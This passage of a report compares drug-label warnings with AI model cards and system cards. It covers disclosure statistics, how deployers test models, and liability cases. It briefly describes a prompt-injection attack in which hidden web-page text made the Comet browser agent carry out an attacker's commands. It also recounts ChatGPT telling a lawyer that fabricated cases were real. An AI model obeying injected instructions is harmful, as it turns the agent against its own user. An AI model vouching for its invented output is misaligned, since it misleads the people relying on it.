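| Drug facts box | Members of the public | Understanding, and the drug they would pick | One questionnaire |
| Quetiapine letters | Doctors | Days of the drug supplied | Two years |
| Pharmacists' visits | Doctors | Prescriptions of the overused drugs | At least nine months |
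| Cards for 42 models | Anyone on Hugging Face | Downloads | Three weeks |
| Impact Assessment Card | Online volunteers | Quality of an email | Two short tasks |
| RiskRAG | Online volunteers | Quality of an explanation, and the model they would pick | Two short tasks |
| Boyd | Engineers | Problems they mentioned | About 25 minutes |
| Erlei and colleagues | Online volunteers | Systems they used, and earnings | 30 decisions |

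Most of the contrast comes from who holds the records. Medicare records what every doctor in its program prescribes, so Sacarny's team could measure the effect of a letter without surveying doctors. AI researchers have no comparable record of what deployers do after reading a document. From outside a company, the best they can get is a number like downloads. A provider can collect better data, as Anthropic did when it recorded how often testers refused dangerous commands.

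The drug evidence suggests that effects measured in experimental sessions will shrink in practice. A facts box more than doubled the share of people who picked the better drug in a hypothetical choice, while letters and visits to doctors changed real prescriptions by between zero and about 15%. The comparison is loose because patients and doctors read different documents, but the setting explains part of the gap. In a session, the researcher gives readers the document and time to read it. Outside a session, many deployers would never receive the document or notice the relevant passage, and those who did would still have to decide whether acting on it was worthwhile.

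A volunteer who picks a speech model for an imaginary broadcaster also has no colleagues to persuade and no contract with the other provider. For these reasons, the AI results are best read as upper limits on what a clearer document could do by itself. They are still useful for drafting, because if a short card produces worse reasoning than a long report among people who have read both, it is unlikely to do better with people who skim.

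The other weakness is duration. The quetiapine letters had a larger effect after two years than after nine months, but the gain in memory from a fact table was already small after six weeks. Nobody has followed readers of an AI document long enough to learn which pattern is more typical, or whether someone who read one good card carefully would read the next one when the provider replaced the model.

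## What AI documentation contains and what deployers say they do with it

Everyone in the RiskRAG experiment received a risk document for each model they considered. A company that searches for a model on its own will often find no such document, or find one copied from another model. Researchers have counted what providers publish across hundreds of thousands of models. They know much less about what deployers do with it, and what they know comes mostly from deployers' own accounts.

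### Cards for models that anyone can download

Nearly every popular model has a model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What came with the model | Models out of 500 | Share |
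|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related content in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is generous because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so a card that mentions security once counts the same as one that reports security test results. They also found that many safety passages are general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. These passages don't explain how the developer tested the model, which failures appeared, or what kind of prompting brings them out. Such disclaimers don't help a bank choose between two models or decide which checks to add.

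The 21.2% figure depends on what counts as a reference. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, and Alibaba has published a usage policy that neither the cards nor the licences mention. Counting it would raise the share to about 40%, although a deployer who read only the Qwen card would not learn of the policy.

Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more, with many keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Qwen. If deployers favoured well-documented models, or pressed developers for better cards, the most-used models should have the fullest cards. The result is only weak evidence that deployers do neither, because all 500 models are popular. Across the whole of Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of models, and half of those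 cards had about 240 words or fewer. Popular models are therefore much more likely to have a card.

Risk disclosures are rare outside the top 500 models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

| Cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share |
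|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk-related section | 64,116 | 14% |
| With a section that mentions any actual risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With risk text not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the drop between the second and third rows comes from 52,983 cards whose developers left the template's request for risk information unanswered. A separate count from the previous month supports the 2.1%. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found risk documentation in 2.2% of 456,545 ready-to-use Hugging Face projects and some documentation of model performance in 15.9%.

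Risk disclosures have also grown more slowly than the library. In the October 2022 snapshot that Rao and colleagues used for comparison, about 13% of cards mentioned an actual risk. By 2024, the number of such cards had more than doubled, but the total number of cards had risen fourteenfold.

Rao and colleagues suspect that copying is common because many new models are modified versions of older ones, and their developers reuse the original text. That text may no longer be true of the modified model. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which some modified models were 21 times as likely as the originals to produce toxic content. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who write documentation for generative models and found them unsure what to document, how to measure it and whose job it was. The maker of the original model can't foresee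 every later use, and the person who modifies it may assume the maker has already covered the risks.

Model cards cover technical matters more consistently than safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the technical categories, while coverage of the safety-critical ones often fell below 50%. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the model's data, training or test results, six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained how the developer protected it against outside attack. Four of the six were among five cards that earlier researchers had praised, so typical cards probably assess risks less often.

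Deployers who choose models by test scores may see even fewer warnings. Chakraborti and colleagues found that among 789 models on Hugging Face's main leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have any risk documentation, even though developers who reported test results were generally much more likely to document risks too.

### The risks in the cards and the harms in the news

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks described in the cards with 869 real incidents from a public database of news reports about harm from AI.

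| Type of risk | Share of risks mentioned in cards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system itself | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

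They conclude that developers have a blind spot about malicious use, mainly fraud, scams and manipulation. The gap is real, but it matters less for deployers than the table suggests. A model card won't deter a criminal who makes a deepfake video to cheat immigrants out of their savings. A bank needs to know that its customers may receive such videos, but it is unlikely to learn this from the card for the model behind its own assistant. Privacy is a better example of missing information that a deployer could use. Leaks of sensitive information account for about 7% of the incidents, and a deployer can limit what data its system can reach.

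The two columns also describe different products. The cards describe models on Hugging Face, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search in which the first female chief executive shown was a Barbie doll. News reports favour dramatic events, and a risk statement that many developers copied counts once for each copy.

Some developers wrote warnings that a deployer could act on. Rao and colleagues found cards that warned of errors in texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), in certain languages, or in recognising a particular emotion. A company that handles long documents or serves speakers of those languages can tell that the warning applies to it. Other developers wrote only that the model "makes mistakes". Drug warnings that named a group of patients often worked better than vague ones, and a warning about long texts is similarly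 precise.

### What closed providers publish

Companies that sell access to their models but don't let anyone download them usually write far more, though they emphasise different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* compares documents from late 2025 and describes OpenAI's document for GPT-5 as having the most extensive sections on safety tests, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 as the most detailed on the behaviour of the whole system. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 focused on refusals, resistance to attack and uses that could be helpful or dangerous.

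Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because they rewrote many of the items and added companies that had never taken part. But scores also fell for most companies scored in both years, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), and some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens after release, including how people use the model and with what effects.

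The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers. The top three, IBM (with a score of 95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Perhaps these customers ask for documentation and get it, which would fit the prediction that deployers respond more to a customer's questionnaire than to a system card. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on how much effort a company put into taking part.

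Providers disclose less about finished products than about the models inside them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. Providers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools it can use and which steps need a person's approval.

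Safety information was missing most often for the products that deployers are most likely to buy. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of it on each agent. They found nothing for 66% of the entries for enterprise agents, which companies use to automate their own work, against 44% for chat assistants. Providers of enterprise agents tended to publish data security certificates instead of tests of the agent's behavior. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Some of these companies may give customers more information under a confidentiality agreement, which a search of public documents would miss.

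Even a published score can be hard to use. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in just over half of cases. Different settings can cause gaps of that size, so a deployer who repeats a provider's test and gets a lower score can't tell whether the provider exaggerated or used different settings.

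### How people who reuse models choose them

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, whose software on GitHub uses such models. The survey ran in April and May 2026 and asked both groups many of the same questions. Consumers are roughly this report's deployers, although some may be individuals working on their own projects.

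When choosing a model, 37.5% of consumers rated documentation as critical, second to the model's size at 40.3%. The percentages imply that 72 people answered this question, so the difference is two people. Only 12.5% rated the reputation of the organisation behind the model as critical.

The survey doesn't show that consumers read documentation for its warnings. A card also covers installation, hardware requirements and the tasks the model can do, and the survey question did not separate these from the warnings. When Ajibode and colleagues asked consumers to pick their three main concerns about reusing a model, the answers were mostly about whether it would work.

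| Concern | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance does not match the claims | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Results hard to reproduce | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Breach of licence terms | 23.2% | 14.0% |
| Hidden bias in the output | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Security weaknesses | 18.9% | 22.0% |

The consumers' distrust of performance claims fits the discrepancies that Reuel and colleagues found between organisations' results. The consumers worried more about licence terms than about bias or security. This supports the prediction that deployers pay most attention to what could bind them legally, though only a few people account for the differences.

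When information was missing, consumers described searching GitHub, research papers and online discussions, running small tests of their own, or switching to another model. One wrote, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". These people were choosing a model, not running one that customers already depended on, and Hugging Face offers plenty of alternatives. Their response therefore may not contradict the prediction that deployers mostly keep a model and change what surrounds it. Doctors were likewise much quicker to stop prescribing montelukast to new patients than to take existing patients off it.

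Consumers were also reacting to a gap in the documentation, not to a disclosed risk. The survey question about a suspected bias or security flaw in a model that people already relied on is more relevant to this report. Consumers answering it emphasised containing the problem, fixing it and testing the result. One gave an answer close to the prediction, describing containment, classification and evaluation, followed by a change of model "if needed".

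Only 22% of producers said they provided complete documentation for more than 80% of their models, and nearly two-thirds of those who answered said time pressure often or always got in the way. Few blamed competition or secrecy. Ajibode and colleagues also report that 65% of producers put test results in the README file, while consumers most often expected them in the model card. Part of this mismatch may be a difference in terminology, because on Hugging Face the model card is the README file.

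The survey's main weakness is its sample. Ajibode and colleagues invited 1,838 consumers, and about one in 20 responded. People willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes answering questions about documentation probably care about it more than those who didn't respond. Respondents may also have described what a careful engineer would do instead of what they did last time. Both biases would make consumers look more attentive to documentation than they are.

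### Testing in place of reading

Interviews suggest that teams building on commercial models learn about a model's faults mainly by using it. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, spoke to 19 people who work on products such as legal research tools, car voice systems and software that writes up medical consultations. Most used a model through a provider's API. The interviews, held between February and May 2025, produced a list of ten ways that teams evaluate a product, and reading the provider's risk documentation is not among them. The interviewers asked about evaluation, so some teams may have read a system card beforehand and not mentioned it.

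Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the field, and 12 began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and judges by feel whether the answers are good enough. Some used public leaderboards to narrow the choice of model, but one described standard tests as "bordering on useless" for the product. A test of general knowledge can't show whether a summary of a consultation is safe, and an engineer explained that one wrong word in such a summary can invalidate the whole clinical report.

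No provider can do this work for these teams, because only they have the product, its users and its data. A data scientist at a large company deliberately gave colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors and think about what protections to build. Watching a system fail gives people a reason to act that a paragraph in a system card can't easily supply. This matches Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that facts are a poor substitute for experience.

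But a team only finds the faults its own tests bring out. A designer who tries 30 prompts will probably miss a rare fault, and one who doesn't think to attack the product won't see how it responds to an attack. A provider that has run thousands of attacks knows about this kind of fault, and disclosure is the obvious way for a deployer to learn of it, so disclosure is most needed for the faults a vibe check is likely to miss.

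Teams also struggled to act on the faults they did find, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". A chatbot that searches company documents may give a wrong answer because the search found the wrong page, because the team's instructions were unclear, or because the model invented something. Without knowing which, the team doesn't know what to change. A provider's account of how the model tends to fail could help if it described failures in enough detail for teams to recognise them.

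Large companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited their own sample through professional networks, social media and conferences, so it probably leaves out companies that deploy a model without testing it.

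Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies, and concluded in 2024 that there was limited evidence linking documentation to better results. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with any evidence from practice. Designers had usually tested their methods by filling in the forms themselves, which doesn't show that busy readers will use them. Some documentation writers also feared that readers would mistake a description of safeguards for a guarantee of safety.

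Makers of certified health-record software in the U.S. had to supply what officials call a model card for AI tools that make predictions about patients. According to a letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026), the card covers a tool's intended use, intended patients, known risks, training data and external validation. In December 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as a reason.

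That reason is weaker than it sounds, because patients' results alone would not show whether a hospital had read the card and tested the tool on its own patients or had filed the card unread. A card could also help a hospital choose a tool without visibly changing treatment afterwards. To judge the cards, ONC would need to know how many hospitals opened them and what those hospitals did next.

### Cases

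Companies rarely announce that they rejected a product, let alone say which passage of a system card persuaded them. Public reports of AI problems often involve a risk that someone other than the provider disclosed, or a decision made for reasons other than a disclosed risk.

AI browsers are one example. They have a built-in agent that can read pages, fill in forms and buy things, which exposes them to prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers reported that hidden text on a web page could make Perplexity's browser, Comet, carry out an attacker's commands, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no testing by outsiders and no sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits the damage an agent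 can do).

An IT department that banned Comet would therefore have had to rely on the researchers' reports, because there was no provider's evaluation. This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that watchdogs mostly do their own tests. Amazon objected to Comet and threatened legal action, but its complaint was that the agent did not identify itself when it visited Amazon's site, so this was not a response to the security risk.

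OpenAI did publish a system card for its competing ChatGPT Agent, with results on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), invented facts and several other risks. OpenAI also made the agent ask the user's permission before sensitive steps such as paying for something. As with the default limits on GPT-6 Astra, businesses got that protection whether or not they read the card.

Lawyers' use of chatbots is a well-known case in which a published warning had little effect. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the program sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that cited fake decisions from ChatGPT. The lawyer who had used it told the judge he had not realised it could produce fake cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that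 they were.

In his case the warning failed early in the chain, since he either missed it or did not understand that it covered court decisions. That explanation doesn't fit the many lawyers who have filed invented citations since newspapers around the world reported the story, because most of them had probably heard of the risk. They could easily have looked up each case, and they had a personal professional duty to do so. Based on the earlier comparison between prescribers and deployers, lawyers should have been among the most responsive readers.

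A general warning, like a disclaimer in every chatbot answer, doesn't help a lawyer tell which of 20 citations is false. A firm that wanted a reliable check could use software to look up every citation before sending out a document, so that nobody has to remember the warning.

These filings don't show that lawyers in general ignore warnings. A lawyer who finds a false citation and deletes it leaves no public record, while one who doesn't check may end up in a published judgment. Nobody knows how many lawyers check for each one who doesn't. Decisions not to deploy are hidden in the same way, because a company that reads about a fault and rejects the product has no accident to report. Public cases can show how a warning fails, but they make warnings look less effective than they are.

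## How liability shapes what is disclosed

A company that writes a drug label or a system card has to consider how a court would read the text as well as whether doctors or deployers will understand it. If someone is harmed, the company's best defence may be that it gave a clear warning, but any frank admission in the text may be the best evidence against it. Drug makers have worked under both pressures for decades, while AI providers are only beginning to learn how courts will treat their documents.

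### The duty to warn

In American law, the maker of a product has a duty to warn of dangers it knows or should know about. Someone who sues for failure to warn usually has to prove that the warning was inadequate and that an adequate one would have prevented the injury. To settle the second point, the court has to decide whether one particular reader would have acted differently.

Most American states apply the learned intermediary rule to prescription drugs. Under this rule, a drug maker that adequately warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient. Patients can get the drug only through a doctor, who knows their history and can weigh the risk for each of them. A patient harmed because of a poor warning to the doctor can still sue the maker.

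A patient's case can depend on whether the doctor read the warning. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow sued over the suicide of her husband, whose doctor had prescribed him the antidepressant Zoloft. The doctor testified that he had not read the label. The federal courts rejected the claim because a stronger warning could not have changed his decision. The reasoning is sound, but it means that a maker can win a case because the doctor did not read its warning.

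Warnings also expose their readers to lawsuits. In The Hospitalist's *Boxed warnings*, the physician Paul Axelsen explains that lawyers can use a boxed warning to make a doctor look reckless for prescribing the drug, although the warning does not define the standard of care. He adds that there is no reliable system for making sure doctors know about boxed warnings.

### Why FDA approval did not protect Wyeth

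The leading case on drug labels is the US Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. Phenergan causes irreversible gangrene if it enters an artery. A physician assistant injected it directly into a vein, a method called IV push, and some of it reached an artery. Doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

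Phenergan's label already mentioned gangrene and amputation, but it had no specific warning about IV push and did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead. Trial evidence showed that a drip removes nearly all of the danger, because staff start it with salt water, which does not flow properly if the tube is in the wrong place. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because the clinic had already settled with her. The physician assistant had given more than the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of pain, but the jury decided that these mistakes did not excuse Wyeth.

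Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label and that federal law therefore barred the claim. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority gave two main reasons:

1. Wyeth could have obeyed both the FDA and the state's law. FDA rules let a maker strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier injections had ended in amputation, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967.
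2. Congress had never meant FDA approval to replace lawsuits. It had barred some claims over medical devices in 1976 but had never done the same for prescription drugs. The justices added that the FDA had 11,000 drugs to monitor, and that makers know more about their own products.

An approved label is thus a minimum, and the maker remains responsible for its contents while the drug is on sale. If approval by an expert agency did not protect Wyeth, an AI provider is unlikely to be protected by a system card that nobody outside the company approved.

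Wyeth lost because its label described a danger without giving clinicians instructions for avoiding it. The prompt-injection passage in the GPT-6 Astra card also lacks such instructions, as drug labels still often do. In a 2026 study of 627 possible side effects, Sartori and co-authors found that a median of only 30% of the official documents gave complete instructions for preventing or limiting the harm, and 22% for monitoring it.

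### Whether lawsuits make labels longer

In the preamble to a new rule on label format, the FDA (2006) argued that fear of such lawsuits was pushing makers to add speculative risks to labels, which made the serious risks harder for doctors to appreciate. It called this "defensive labeling" and warned that it could also discourage doctors from prescribing useful drugs. The agency also said that its approval should block many failure-to-warn claims, but in Levine's case the Supreme Court gave that statement no weight, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without consulting anyone.

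Jon Duke and colleagues used software to count the side effects on 5,602 American drug labels in December 2009, according to *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* in Psychiatric News. The average label listed about 70 and the longest 525. Duke said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2011) that much of this had less to do with real toxicity than with protecting manufacturers from lawsuits, but this was his opinion and the count did not test it.

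Explanations other than liability fit Duke's figures equally well. The median number of listed side effects was 43 for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the most recent decade, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy. Duke pointed out that newer drugs have also gone through stricter trials and closer monitoring, both of which turn up more side effects. The 200 most-dispensed drugs had longer lists than the rest, but a popular drug produces more reports of harm as well as more people who might sue.

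A better test is to compare the same drug in countries with different legal systems. In *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information*, Eriksson, Aagaard and colleagues (2014) compared the side effects listed for 40 drugs in American and Danish documents. They suggested that fear of lawsuits might explain the longer American lists but did not investigate it. Their counts can be used to partly check this explanation, because for 11 of the drugs both documents seemed to rely on the same clinical study.

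| Evidence behind the two documents | Drugs | Side effects listed in the US | Side effects listed in Denmark | How much longer the US lists were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clinical study | 11 | 1,109 | 906 | 22% |
| Not identifiably the same study | 29 | 2,569 | 1,539 | 67% |
| All drugs | 40 | 3,678 | 2,445 | 50% |

Most of the gap disappears when the evidence is the same. Lawsuits could explain some or all of the remaining 22%, but so could differences in how the two countries' regulators edit a list.

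Two heartburn drugs in the sample also count against a purely legal explanation. The American document for esomeprazole listed 154 side effects and the Danish one listed 54. For omeprazole, the American document listed 55 and the Danish one 50. AstraZeneca made both drugs, which are chemically almost the same, and faced the same American courts over each. Something other than the courts must explain why the American list for esomeprazole was nearly three times as long as the one for omeprazole.

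Canada fits the theory even less well. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Speaking the same language?*, Canadian documents for top-selling drugs listed about 50% more side effects than American ones, although Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Canadian companies may copy the American list and add to it, in which case American lawsuits could lengthen Canadian documents too. Even so, countries with more lawsuits do not always have longer labels.

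Changes in the law offer another way to test whether liability lengthens labels. In 2011 and 2013 the Supreme Court gave makers of generic drugs a defence against failure-to-warn claims, as the law firm Duane Morris' *FDA Withdraws Proposed Generic Drug Labeling Rule* explains. Generic makers have to copy the brand maker's label, so the rulings matter most for drugs whose brand maker has left the market. RAPS reports an FDA count of 1,170 such drugs out of about 5,600. If liability lengthens labels, the labels of these drugs should have gained side effects more slowly after 2011 than before, compared with the labels of drugs that a brand maker still sells. The comparison would be imperfect, because a brand maker that leaves the market also stops looking for new harms.

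Lawsuits probably lengthen labels somewhat, since people in the industry say they leave nothing out for fear of being sued. But a speaker quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Drug Event Reporting* (2007) said many people wrongly believe the FDA requires every reported reaction on the label, a belief that would produce long lists even without lawsuits. Listing more side effects would not have helped Wyeth, because gangrene was already on the label.

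Fear of lawsuits may do more damage to summaries than to full documents. When the FDA introduced a half-page summary at the front of the label, drug makers worried that patients would sue over risks that appeared only in the full text, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. The FDA could require a short summary anyway, and it allows a boxed warning only where it has required one. An AI provider that wrote a one-page summary of risks for deployers would have the same worry, but no regulator would require it to keep the summary short.

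### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's warnings came in a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

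The first ground depended on the warnings. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the judge thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had repeatedly told users, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information. AEI, a think tank, quotes a passage in which the judge also relied on more specific messages from ChatGPT, which had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed.

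The court also ruled that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault and could not recover damages. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn had also cited the warnings to dispute fault, arguing that a company is not negligent if it works to reduce false answers and tells users to expect some anyway. They reported that the judge adopted all their arguments.

The case was unusually favourable to OpenAI, though providers could easily conclude from it that a general disclaimer is enough. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. The ruling also came from a state trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it. Riehl had seen specific warnings as well as general ones, so the ruling doesn't show whether a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have been enough alone.

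Defamation law also gives disclaimers unusual force, because it depends on what a reader would believe. A disclaimer can defeat a claim if a court finds that a reasonable reader would have doubted the answer, even if many actual readers do not. The lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases did so despite having access to the same general warning as Riehl.

### Injury claims against chatbot makers

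Claims for physical injury raise a different problem, because a warned user may still come to harm. These claims multiplied in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida had sued OpenAI and that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had settled. Courts had also rejected chatbot makers' use of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In October, the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

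The warnings at issue vary. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

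As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no verdict on whether a chatbot maker had warned its users adequately. Settlements do not answer the question, so providers are drafting documents without knowing what a court will consider an adequate warning.

A disclaimer is likely to be a weaker defence in these cases than in Walters's. The pastor's case is partly about the advice itself, and American courts do not generally accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safer design. A jury may also doubt that a distressed teenager would take in a notice under the chat window. If liability were the main reason for medical disclaimers, they should have become more common as the lawsuits increased, but in Sharma's tests newer models hardly gave any. Providers may be relying on their terms of use and the fixed notice instead.

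### Whether a deployer can be a learned intermediary

Most of these claimants used ChatGPT directly. When a bank builds an assistant on OpenAI's model, however, the bank's role is roughly like the doctor's. Its customers can reach the model only through the bank, and OpenAI has no practical way to warn them, so a provider could argue that it met its duty by warning the bank.

The argument is weak for most deployers. The learned intermediary rule relies on a trained, licensed professional who decides about one patient at a time, and a bank has nobody in that position. The provider may also be able to see the requests that reach its model, whereas Wyeth could not watch the injection.

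A deployer with qualified staff fits the role of learned intermediary better. A solicitor at a law firm who reads each draft before it goes to a client knows the client, understands the subject and can reject the advice. Anthropic already requires this kind of review for some kinds of consumer advice, which comes close to creating a learned intermediary by contract.

For other businesses, courts may prefer a broader rule for products sold to knowledgeable buyers, which sometimes lets a maker rely on the buyer to pass on a warning. Whether the maker can do so depends on how dangerous the product is, how reliable the buyer seems and how hard it would be to reach the final user. A provider that knew a deployer was ignoring its policy would struggle to argue that relying on that deployer was reasonable.

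How courts settle this could affect whether deployers read system cards. A deployer that might have to pay for ignoring a disclosed risk has a strong reason to look for it. But if courts followed *Motus*, a provider sued over a vague card could defend itself by proving that the deployer never opened it. Providers would then gain little in court from making their cards easier to read.

### Broad warnings and silence

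A warning can protect its author from liability, so a cautious lawyer will want one that covers every possible complaint. This favours broad boilerplate that applies to any model. Admitting a specific failure can also prove that the author knew of a danger, so the same lawyer will want to leave specific failures out.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 gives companies a new reason to stay silent about risks. Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders at length and write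 that the companies are "not wrong". The quotations include remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman from 2015 about AI ending the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance that things go very badly.

The complaint also cites a document that Anthropic had filed two days earlier in preparation for selling shares. In it, Anthropic stated that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies include such statements partly because investors can sue over risks left out of these documents, but the plaintiffs are now using this one as evidence in their effort to stop Anthropic's work.

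The suit is only weeks old, and a judge may well reject such a sweeping demand. Most of the quotations in those opening pages come from interviews, essays and other public statements. A system card would be more useful to someone suing over a particular injury, because it can show that the provider had measured the fault behind that injury before release.

Leaving out a known danger is also risky, because it can lead to a failure-to-warn claim. The trial record in Levine's case included Wyeth's correspondence with the FDA going back decades, so the missing warning did not hide what the company knew. The safest course for a provider may be to name each kind of risk in general terms and omit how often it occurs and under what conditions, but deployers need those details.

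Take the hospital whose transcription tool sometimes invents sentences during long silences. The wording and figures below are invented.

| What the provider writes | Its legal effect | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Outputs may be inaccurate. Users should verify all results." | Covers almost any error | The provider will blame the hospital for notes that nobody checked |
| Nothing about silences | Gives a plaintiff nothing to quote, but supports a claim that the provider hid the fault | Nothing from this card alone |
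| "The model added text in 1.4% of recordings with pauses over ten seconds." | Shows that the provider warned of the fault, and that it knew | Cut the pauses, and check the notes where they occur |

The first kind of sentence is useful because a hospital can learn from it who will bear the cost of an error. The hospital should then assume it needs its own checks and budget for them. It can't infer that the model is especially inaccurate, because the provider would probably use the same words for an excellent one.

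Omissions are easiest to spot by comparing a model's card with the card for the previous model. If the old card gave a figure for invented text and the new one only describes it with a word such as "improved", the hospital should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since providers change their tests and run out of time. The hospital can ask in writing, because a false answer would be evidence against the provider. If the provider refuses to answer, the hospital has good reason to run its own test on a few hundred recordings.

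The third kind deserves the most trust. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that exposed the speaker to liability, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they are true. Similarly, a provider has little to gain in court from inventing a 1.4% failure rate. The figure may still be too low, since the provider chose the recordings, but the fault is almost certainly real.

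The published cards contain all three kinds of text. Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Fable included damaging admissions, so fear of lawsuits had not stopped the company from publishing them by then. No one has shown that lawyers caused the fall in Foundation Model Transparency Index scores between 2024 and 2025. If the suit makes providers more guarded, cards published after November 2026 should start to omit specific failure rates for tests that earlier cards reported.

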